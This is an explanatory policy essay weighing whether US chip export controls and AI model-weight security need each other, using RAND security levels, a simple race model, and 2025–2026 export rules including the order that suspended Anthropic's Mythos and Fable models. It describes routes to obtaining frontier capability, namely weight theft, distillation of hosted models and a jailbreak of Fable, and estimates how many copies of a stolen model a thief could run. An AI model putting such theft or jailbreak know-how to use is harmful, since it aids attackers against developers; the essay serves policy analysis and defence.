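# Chip export controls and the security of AI model weights: does each need the other?

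## What chip controls and weight security each try to prevent

US law restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China. American AI developers also guard their trained models against theft, though this is mostly company practice rather than a legal requirement. Supporters of these measures worry that a rival, above all China, will field AI systems as capable as the best American ones, or do so sooner than it otherwise could. How far either measure can prevent this depends on what an AI model is, what it takes to make one, and how many other ways there are to obtain one.

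### What a model is made of

A modern AI model is a very large network of simple calculating units. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that give the strength of each connection between units. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets these weights. The model processes an example and makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computation and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

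The usual word for computing power is compute, and the amount a developer gets is a product:

compute = number of chips × top speed of each × share of that speed in actual use × time

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses this relation to estimate what training runs cost, and assumes that developers get only 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's rated speed in pre-training. A developer short of good chips can therefore buy more of the worse ones, train for longer, or get more of the rated speed out of each chip. Export rules limit only the number and quality of the chips.

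Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and compute was its biggest operating expense, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The company told prospective shareholders that its frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their day, depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute".

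Training a model produces a file of weights that is easy to copy. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3 as a download of 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second would transfer it in about three and a half hours. A model that can take months and a great deal of money to train can therefore be copied in an afternoon. The file's size does help defenders, because terabytes of data are easier to spot or slow down on their way out than a design idea that an engineer can remember.

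### Three uses of chips

People commonly divide a developer's chips between training models and running them. Running a finished model to get answers or work from it is called inference, and it takes a great deal of compute to do this for hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Newer models also need more compute per answer, because they work through intermediate steps before they reply.

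Before the final training run for a model it releases, a developer runs smaller experiments, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, which had disclosed their spending in order to list on the stock exchange, the figures were 22.6 per cent (MiniMax) and 12.3 per cent (Z.ai). This is a small sample, and the estimates have wide margins of error. Spending also overstates the amount of computation that goes into experiments, because they leave chips idle more often. Still, all three companies spent most of the money on work other than the final runs.

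Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to repeat the final training run or any of the experiments that led up to it. But they still need chips to run the model and to do the experiments that lead to the next one.

### The two policies

Chip controls are export rules that require a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or access to them, to certain countries or companies. Washington first restricted particular Chinese firms. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting the computing power used for frontier AI, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). The wider policy also covers chipmaking equipment and technical support, so it affects what China can make as well as what it can buy. Washington added restrictions in 2023 and 2024. It later required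 a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia aimed at the Chinese market, which left the company with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. The rules have never been a complete ban. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with an earlier version of the rules. Buyers can also try to get round the rules by smuggling or otherwise diverting legally exported chips, or by remotely renting chips in a data centre abroad.

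Weight security measures keep a developer's model weights from outsiders and disloyal insiders. They include encryption, guarded buildings, staff vetting, and software that lets employees use a model without being able to copy it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed about thirty experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, catalogued 38 kinds of attack, and proposed five Security Levels, each corresponding to a class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, which roughly estimate the people, time and money used in a single operation.

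| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
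| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

A system at any of the first four levels "can likely" defeat the kind of attacker that level is meant to stop. For SL5, RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so. Each level adds to the measures of the one below, and the measures become expensive. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, the weights must also sit on a network with no outside connection unless customers are using the model. SL4 and SL5 are the relevant levels for defending against China. The top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred SL4-class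 operations a year, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

### Five routes to the same capability

A rival could get a frontier model's capabilities in several ways, some of which require more chips than others.

| Route | What the rival still needs chips for | Effect of chip controls | Effect of weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a model | Experiments, training, inference | Direct, at every stage | None |
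| Steal the weights | Inference and any further training | Limits how much the thief can run | Direct |
| Distil a hosted model | Training the copy, inference | Partial | Slight |
| Learn the methods | Experiments, training, inference, but less for the same result | Direct, though weaker | Slight |
| Download published weights | Inference and any further training | Limits how much the user can run | None |

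Theft is the quickest of these for a rival that can manage it. Besides the weights file, a thief needs the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which RAND thought it might be possible to infer from the weights. The thief can then run the model without the restrictions or monitoring that its maker imposes on customers.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher can be a hosted model, one that a company runs on its own machines and lets customers query, so the weights never leave those machines. Distillation can take little data. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Because the student learns from an existing model, distillation spreads existing abilities and does not by itself push past the leaders. RAND counts it among the attacks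 on weights and, from SL3 upwards, recommends a cap on queries from any one account, but a developer that sells access to its model still has to answer customers' queries.

Methods are harder to secure than weights because they exist in code, documents and conversation, and some of the most valuable are short enough to reveal in an overheard phone call. They also reduce the need for chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen training recipe carries over to later models, but only someone with the compute, data and engineers to act on it can use it. Weight security helps protect methods a little, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques used to produce them.

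The American government has also tried restricting hosted models directly. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the Commerce Department required Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Such a rule affects distillation, because a rival has to query a model to train on its answers, but it is neither a chip control nor a weight-security measure.

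### Why leading Chinese developers publish their weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, while a closed model is available only through its owner's service. American companies such as Meta pioneered releasing open-weight models, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in it.

Jin and colleagues trace this partly to state policy. China's 14th Five-Year Plan made open source part of national digital strategy, a 2025 government document called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem", and Xi Jinping urged open-source development at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026. There is also a business reason, since outside developers adapt and improve a published model at no cost to its maker, much as Android drew phone makers and programmers to a common system. Jin and colleagues found that the best of the adapted versions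 in each size class repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, and that small models gained the most.

The remaining motive is resilience, because a firm that can run and modify a model locally does not depend on a foreign supplier who may cut it off. Around major American policy announcements, developers' weekly copying of language-model code rose by 0.143 copies per repository for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. This is consistent with the idea that restrictions encourage openness but does not prove it, because the number of Chinese open models was growing fast in the same years, which would have drawn in Chinese developers anyway. Official support for open collaboration also goes back to 2015, well before the chip controls. Publishing a model also lets other people run it on their own hardware, which suits a company that is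 short of chips.

The habit of publishing weights complicates both American policies. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and had released the weights by 27 July. If a leading Chinese developer reaches some capability, by whatever route, the rest of the world may have it within days, and nobody can recall the published weights. RAND observes that securing copies of a model is pointless once the model is public. Securing a closed model also loses much of its point once a published model can do the same things. Securing American weights therefore protects a lead only for as long as a rival takes to match a capability after it appears in the leading models, and chip controls are meant to lengthen that lag.

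### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two things complements if each does more when the other is in place, and substitutes if each does less. Locks on a house's front and back doors are complements, because a burglar who finds one door locked will try the other. A burglar alarm and a loud dog are closer to substitutes, because an alarm adds less to a house that already has the dog.

The same test applies to policies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would be three months behind with neither policy, six with chip controls alone, four with weight security alone, and twelve with both. Chip controls then add three months when security is poor and eight when it is good, so the two policies are complements. If both together gave only six months, chip controls would add three months when security is poor but only two when it is good, and the policies would be substitutes.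 Even in the first case, chip controls do not strictly need weight security, because they add three months without it. Saying that one policy needs the other means that it achieves almost nothing alone, which is a much stronger claim than saying that they work well together.

People disagree about whether the stronger claim is true of chips and weights. Some think each policy is close to pointless without the other, because a state can get advanced models either by stealing them or by buying the chips to train its own. Others reply that chip controls keep much of their value after a theft, because the thief still needs chips to run the model for many users or automated workers at once, and to research its successor while the stolen copy goes out of date. Some critics think that denying chips achieves little in any case, or even backfires by pushing Chinese developers towards efficient methods,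 home-made chips and open models that the whole world then adopts. If they are right, better weight security would not make the chip controls worthwhile, and guarding weights would have to be justified without them.

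## The view that each policy is pointless without the other

People who think each policy is close to pointless alone believe that a theft of model weights would cancel any delay the chip controls had imposed, and that a rival with enough chips would soon match any model an American company had guarded at great expense. Anyone who believes both claims should want the United States to adopt both policies or save the cost of both.

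### Copying what the chips produce

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned about the theft of model weights in 2024, in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*. He thought American companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, by 2027. He expected the country to spend trillions of dollars on the effort, but wrote that "none of that matters if China or others can simply steal the model weights". In his view, whoever copies the weights immediately matches years of spending and research. He compared this to the Nazis obtaining an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

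Model weights fall somewhere between a bomb's design and the bomb itself, since a thief needs chips to run a stolen model. In the 1940s, a country whose spies stole the design of an atomic bomb still had to make plutonium or enrich uranium, which was the hard part. Governments could therefore slow the spread of nuclear weapons by guarding the material, even after the designs had leaked. If weights were like a bomb's design, chip controls would keep working after a theft for the same reason. Aschenbrenner treats weights as the bomb itself, which would make chip controls useless once the weights were stolen.

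Aschenbrenner most fears that China will steal the weights of a model that can do AI research by itself, just as an American company is about to use that model to improve its systems far faster than people could. China could then start the same process, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. He wants a lead of a year or two so that developers have time to make such systems safe. With a lead of only a month or two, he expects both sides to race ahead and take enormous risks.

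His claim is narrower than the slogan that chip controls are useless without security. He approved of the controls, and in 2024 he thought weight security did not yet matter much, because GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods used to produce them. His main short-term worry was the theft of methods. He guessed that chip controls might triple what Chinese developers pay for compute, and estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. On those numbers, a year's worth of leaked American methods would cancel the effect of the controls.

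The figure for methods is plausible, since the historical estimate of a halving every eight months is equivalent to 2.8 times a year. If Aschenbrenner is right, even perfect weight security would leave the larger vulnerability, leaks of methods, unaddressed. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and outsiders have no good way to check whether the breakthroughs leaked.

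The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from 2025, links theft to the chip controls more directly. It lists the controls among the reasons the United States could keep its lead, which experts then put at seven to ten months, but only if theft is prevented. The most tempting targets are models that a company is still testing or uses only for its own research, because these are more advanced than anything on sale. A Chinese developer that stole one could distil its abilities into smaller, cheaper models and so "bypass U.S. semiconductor export controls". DeepSeek had already distilled its own R1 model into smaller ones.

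A thief can partly get around the need for chips to run a stolen model by distilling it, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. The thief has to run the large model only long enough to produce training examples, and may not need many. Serving customers with the smaller model then costs a fraction as much. But it won't have all of the original's abilities, and those it is worst at may be the ones that made the original worth stealing.

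The argument that chip sales would make weight security pointless is simpler. Securing one model's weights does not stop anyone from training another model. Aschenbrenner himself doubts that secrecy alone would preserve the American lead, since China "may well be able to brutely outbuild the US". He was thinking of electricity and construction, but data centres also need chips, so the same worry is a reason to withhold them.

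Security measures also slow research. Aschenbrenner gives the example of measures that slow American research by 10 per cent, and thinks the delay is well worth it if the alternative is to have everything stolen. At 90 per cent of normal speed, a year's progress takes about 13.3 months. Losing those 1.3 months is worthwhile if it keeps a rival a year behind, but not if the rival can build the same thing within weeks.

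### A race between two routes

Whether either policy is pointless alone depends on how fast the other route is. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out a simple way to calculate this, as part of a study of when a developer should publish a powerful model. Each route to a capability has a rate. A rate of 0.5 a year means that a rival using only that route would succeed after two years on average. The chance of success is the same every week, however long the rival has been trying. The rival needs only one route to work, so the rates add up:

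expected wait = 1 ÷ (sum of the rates of all routes)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival can build a model at a rate of 1.0 a year and steal it at a rate of 0.5. The combined rate is 1.5 a year, so the expected wait is 8 months. Suppose also that chip controls halve the rate of building and weight security cuts the rate of theft to 0.1.

| Policies in place | Rate of building | Rate of theft | Expected wait | Gain |
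|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 0.5 | 8 months | |
| Chip controls | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | 4 months |
| Weight security | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10.9 months | 2.9 months |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 months | 12 months |

Chip controls alone gain 4 months and weight security alone gains 2.9, for a total of 6.9, but the two policies together gain 12. Chip controls therefore add 9.1 months when weight security is already in place, and weight security adds 8 months when chip controls are.

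This result doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. If *b* is the rate of building and *s* is the rate of stealing, the expected wait is 1/(*b* + *s*). A small cut in *b* lengthens the wait by 1/(*b* + *s*)² per unit of the cut, and this gain grows as *s* shrinks. The cross-derivative, which measures how much the effect of changing one rate depends on the other, is 2/(*b* + *s*)³. It is positive at any rates, so the two policies are always complements in this model. It also rises steeply as the rates fall, from about 0.6 in the example with neither policy to about 9.3 with both. A government that has already slowed one route a lot therefore has the most to gain from slowing the other.

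Even so, chip controls in the example gain four months with no help from weight security. How much they gain at other speeds of theft is easy to work out:

| Average time that theft alone would take | Expected wait without chip controls | With chip controls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft is impossible | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 10 years | 10.9 months | 20 months | 9.1 months |
| 2 years | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
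| 1 year | 6 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 4.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 2 months | 1.7 months | 1.8 months | about 4 days |

"Pointless" fairly describes the bottom row and perhaps the one above it, but it is wrong for the rest. The same is true of weight security. If the rival could build the model in three months on average, cutting the rate of theft from 0.5 to 0.1 would gain about eight days. If the security measures also slowed the American developer by 10 per cent, they would do more harm than good.

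The average lead may not show how likely a very long lead is. With neither policy, the rival has a 22 per cent chance of still lacking the capability after a year. Chip controls raise that chance to 37 per cent, weight security to 33 per cent, and both together to 55 per cent. Chip controls multiply the chance by 1.65 with or without weight security. But when theft takes two months on average, they only raise it from 0.09 to 0.15 per cent, a gain that is worth little.

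The claim that each policy achieves nothing without the other is literally true if building a model and stealing one take the same, predictable amount of time. If both take exactly twelve months, slowing only one gains nothing, because the rival takes the other route, but slowing both gains a lot of time. If stealing takes exactly four months and building takes twelve, weight security alone can gain up to eight months, and only the chip controls are pointless alone. People who call both policies useless in isolation are in effect assuming that a rival has two reliable routes of about the same length.

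### Assumptions behind the arithmetic

The formula holds only if the routes are independent, so that what happens on one doesn't affect the others. This is doubtful for chips and theft, because a rival who can't buy chips has more reason to spy. Commey lets each actor choose how hard to try, weighing the value of earlier access against the effort required. The equations imply that an actor whose basic rate falls will try harder, but never hard enough to make up the whole loss. If chip controls pushed the rate of theft in the example from 0.5 to 0.7, the controls would gain two months instead of four. Weight security would then be needed partly because the chip controls had increased the rate of theft.

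Both routes could also speed up together. Aschenbrenner expects China's intelligence services to make AI their top priority once the country's leaders grasp what AI can do, and those leaders would presumably also spend more on data centres. Commey's assumptions rule out such common shocks, which matter because the policies would then be weakest when the stakes were highest.

A constant rate fits theft better than building, because a break-in might succeed in any week, whereas a company that trains models makes steady progress. Suppose instead that building takes a fixed 12 months, or 24 under chip controls, while theft stays random. Chip controls alone then gain 5.7 months, weight security alone gains 2.0, and the two together gain 12.3. The policies are still complements, since the joint gain is well above the 7.7 months that the separate gains add up to.

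The "pointless" argument depends most on the assumption that stolen weights are usable at once. In Commey's model, an actor either has an adequate substitute or does not. If a thief needs a large stock of chips to get much use out of stolen weights, chip controls slow down thieves too and keep some of their value even when theft is easy.

### The AI Diffusion framework

American officials have tried to act on chips and weights together. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security used a single rule to revise the chip controls and add a control on the weights of advanced closed models. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that both came under one worldwide licence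 requirement.

The control on weights, under the new classification 4E091, covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more, except those with open weights. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 35 per cent of that speed, 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule also applied to such models trained abroad if the developer used advanced chips made with American technology. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still export their weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

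The chip part of the rule sorted countries into three groups, which *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes in detail. Eighteen countries, mostly close allies, could buy as many chips as they liked. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Most countries fell in between, and each could buy the equivalent of up to 49,901 H100s in total until the end of 2027, not counting small orders. The aim was to keep these countries at least a generation behind the frontier and to leave fewer spare chips for smugglers to divert.

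The caps alone could not have stopped a country from training a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations. A country that pooled its whole allowance of 49,901 H100s and ran them at 35 per cent of their rated speed could have done so in about 67 days. The control on weights added a second barrier to such a model reaching China. According to CSIS, officials were particularly concerned that a foreign subsidiary would train a very large model on permitted chips and then pass the weights to China.

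Chips also gave Washington some leverage over security. Companies that wanted broad permission to build data centres abroad had to meet 19 requirements, the strictest of which concerned the protection of weights. They had to limit how fast data could leave and restrict users to narrow interfaces, so that nobody could copy a model out quickly. The American government has little authority over how a data centre in Malaysia guards its files, but it can deny the owner chips. This practical reason to join the two policies does not depend on adding up rates, and it holds even if theft and building are separate problems.

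The exemption for open weights let a foreign developer who had trained a model on American chips escape the control on its weights by publishing them. CSIS warned that this would encourage the middle countries to turn to open models, and that China, as the most prolific publisher, would lead that shift. The rule would then have rewarded developers for giving away the kind of weights it was meant to protect from theft. Officials could probably have avoided this only by requiring a license to publish weights.

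CSIS also expected resentment. The middle group included India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, so Washington was telling friendly governments how much computing power they could have. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the Bureau told its officers not to enforce the requirements due to begin on 15 May and promised a replacement. The fullest attempt to join the two policies therefore produced no evidence on whether joining them works.

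### A condition on weights trained in China

US policy again linked chips and weights, though more narrowly, in January 2026, when the United States began to allow case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to make several promises about the buyer. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to users not listed on the licence, or without the Bureau's authorisation. The buyer and its customers must also not give military, intelligence or weapons users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

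As in the Diffusion framework, selling a chip gives Washington a say over the models trained on it. But the condition here is meant to keep Chinese-trained models away from China's armed forces, and it does nothing to stop China from stealing American ones. Read literally, it would also conflict with leading Chinese developers' practice of publishing their weights. A company that had rented H200s could not publish the weights it trained on them, because publication transfers the weights to everyone. Unlike the 2025 framework, the clause has no exemption for open weights.

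Enforcement would be difficult in any case. The Bureau says it will check exporters' certifications however it sees fit, but the exporter relies on what the buyer says, and the buyer relies on its own customers. Refusing the next licence might punish a breach but would not undo it.

Someone who thinks each policy is pointless without the other would consider the H200 rule backwards. More chips let Chinese developers build their own models faster, which makes guarding American weights less valuable. A condition on what the developers do with their models afterwards doesn't restore that value.

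### The June 2026 order on Mythos and Fable

Five months later, the Commerce Department extended export controls beyond chips and weights to the use of finished models. Anthropic received the order that led it to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never before applied export controls to AI models or access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

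Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. Anthropic understood that the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting round the restrictions built into Fable. The fear was that foreign users would get what they wanted by asking the model for it, not by stealing its weights. That adds another route to the race, one that neither chip controls nor weight security can close.

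The Commerce Department soon eased the order. In late June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, but reserved the right to change the list and the scope of the licence requirement, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, which calls export controls a blunt tool for the job, reports that the permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. By 1 July the department had lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, deal with them and cooperate with the government.

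Anthropic disputed the order's factual basis. The company had seen a demonstration in which someone got Fable to find a few minor software flaws that were already public, and it found that other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no developer could release a new model. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government published no evidence that would let anyone check its account. But if Anthropic was right, the order had the same fault that people find in chip controls without weight security, in that it blocked one route to an ability while others stayed open.

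Lawyers and politicians objected to how broad the order was and how the department made it. Just Security points out that earlier letters had usually concerned dealings with particular companies, whereas this one covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Lutnick had stretched laws about the transfer of technology to cover the mere use of a model. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), lawmakers asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the law requires before the department controls an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that, in his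 view, the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reports.

The order also cut off businesses and governments in allied countries, whom nobody had meant to stop. They lost access without warning and with no remedy under their contracts, Woodward and Rogoyski note, and some of them would have wanted the models to defend their own networks. Commey built his model to examine this danger. A capable state has several other ways of getting what a developer withholds, while a hospital or a small software team may have none. At his illustrative rates, a sophisticated adversary has a 61 per cent chance of finding a substitute within a year, compared with 50 per cent for ordinary defenders. Restricting a model can therefore hold back defenders for longer than attackers. Restriction may still be the better choice, because it also keeps the model from the many petty criminals who would never have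 found a substitute.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that such orders damage the American lead they are meant to protect. They say that a ban on foreign nationals denies most engineers at American developers access to their own companies' best models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad. That overstates the problem, since many people born abroad have become American citizens, but losing even a much smaller share would seriously harm a research team.

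Their other complaint is that the order drove customers towards Chinese open-weight models. The day after Anthropic switched off its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, advertising that any business could download and run it regardless of borders. Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the order explains at most the timing of the release and the way it was advertised. But a foreign company that had just lost access to Fable had a good reason to consider GLM-5.2.

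## The view that chip controls still matter after a theft

Other researchers think that chip controls would keep much of their value even if China stole a frontier model, because China would still need chips to run the model, improve it and train a successor. Aschenbrenner compares weights to a finished atomic bomb, but these researchers see them as only the bomb's design and chips as the enriched uranium.

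### Matching the best model with fewer chips

Lennart Heim, who studies AI chips and policy, set out the reasoning in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, and urged policymakers not to overreact when they did. A country with few chips can still put enough of them into one training run, just as a small factory can still turn out one excellent product. But it will struggle to make that product in bulk, to support several leading companies at once, or to try many research ideas side by side. Heim suggests measuring AI leadership by how many "virtual employees" an economy can run, and puts the American advantage in compute at roughly ten times. (A chart in the same article gives the United States 77 per cent of capacity and China 12, which is closer to six times.)

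Heim was writing about models that Chinese companies train themselves, but his argument also applies to stolen ones. If China stole the best American model, it could still run only a sixth or a tenth as many copies as the United States could.

His forecast of parity was premature. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* still put American models at least several months ahead. This barely weakens his main point, which he meant to hold even at parity. A better objection is that the number of copies a country runs is a poor guide to how much it benefits from them. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects China to do best at applying AI, because it already leads in most advanced manufacturing and its government can override worries about lost jobs. With a tenth of the AI workers, China could then get more than a tenth of the benefit.

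Anthropic argues that chips matter for improving models as well as for using them. Developers find better methods by running experiments, which take compute, and a better method lets every chip do more. The company therefore calls such improvements a multiplier of compute and "not a substitute for it". It says a shortage of chips would also hamper distillation, since the copier needs some minimum amount of compute. Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if the government closed the loopholes in the chip controls and curbed distillation.

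Anthropic would profit from such policies. It competes with Chinese developers for customers, and controls that hold them back may also leave more chips for American buyers. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which urged the government to keep and strengthen that rule, described the company as one of the ten most valuable private companies in the country. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that restricting access to models may favour large AI companies. Still, Heim, who had no model to sell, reached much the same conclusion about chips.

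### The running costs of a stolen model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that stealing model weights was becoming less rewarding. Developers used to improve their models mainly by spending more compute on training, but since 2024 they have also relied on longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer. Ord imagines a case in which training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-4, while the compute spent on each answer grows a hundredfold. A thief would then avoid only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model, which falls about fourfold a year anyway. The thief would still pay the running costs, which would be much larger at the scale of a leading company.

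The hundredfold increase also means that a given stock of chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks as it could with an equally capable model that needed no extra reasoning.

In the October 2025 revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord concluded that the shift to inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. The softer wording is right. High running costs make the saving on training a smaller share of the total, but they don't reduce it in dollars. And a country that could not have trained the model gets something it could not otherwise have had at any price.

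The argument also depends on when the reasoning happens. A developer can have a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeat the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go in this way. If developers can do the same with language models, which Ord considers far from certain, a thief who steals the weights will get abilities that took enormous amounts of compute to produce, without needing that compute.

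Ord also thinks long reasoning could make chip controls less effective. Training benefits from having all the chips in one place, whereas a company can answer questions from many smaller data centres. That makes the chips harder to trace, though the thief still needs just as many.

*Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to rival states and suggests that the country with the most chips and electricity might come out ahead even if another steals its model. But the post adds that models that owe their abilities to long reasoning may be smaller, which makes them easier to copy out of a data centre. Reliance on long reasoning could therefore make weights easier to steal as well as harder to exploit.

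### How many copies a thief could run

A rough calculation shows how much the shortage of chips would matter. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, a model does about two operations for each of its active parameters, the weights that it uses for that token. (Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time.) A model with 200 billion active parameters therefore needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. If an H100 delivers 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 30 per cent of its rated speed, then:

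tokens per second = (3 × 10^14) ÷ (4 × 10^11) = 750

At 50 tokens a second for each copy, one chip can run 15 copies at once.

| Chips | Copies running at once | Tasks a day at 10,000 tokens each | Tasks a day at 1 million tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 650,000 | 6,500 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 million | 650 million | 6.5 million |

The last column shows the effect of longer reasoning. The same number of copies run, but each takes over five hours to finish a task instead of about three minutes.

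These figures are upper limits. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, assumes that OpenAI gets only about 10 per cent of its chips' rated speed when it serves customers. At that rate, every figure in the table would fall by two-thirds. Memory also limits the number of copies. The chips' fast memory must hold the model's weights and a record of what each copy has read and written so far, and the chips must reread this material to produce each new token. By Dean's figures, an H100 holds about 90 gigabytes and can read 3.6 terabytes a second.

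A model the size of Kimi K3, whose weights fill 1.56 terabytes, would need 18 such chips to load. A hundred chips would have about 7.4 terabytes of memory left after loading it. If each copy's record takes up 10 gigabytes, an invented but reasonable figure, there is room for about 740 copies. Reading a chip's full memory takes 25 milliseconds, so each copy can produce at most 40 tokens a second. Total output is then about 40 per cent of the upper limit in the table. Longer reasoning reduces output further, because the records grow and fewer fit.

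A thief can make each copy of a stolen model faster by running fewer copies, but only if the chips have fast links. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that chips linked only in small groups, as H100s are, can do the first stage of training for a large model but cannot run a large reasoning model at high speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix eases that problem for China by linking 384 Huawei chips.

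These corrections would make little difference to a hacking team. The largest cyber operations on RAND's scale involve about 1,000 specialists, and a team with 100 chips could run 740 copies of the model continuously. Those chips would cost $4 million at Dean's assumed price of $40,000 per H100. Export controls are unlikely to stop a government from getting so few chips.

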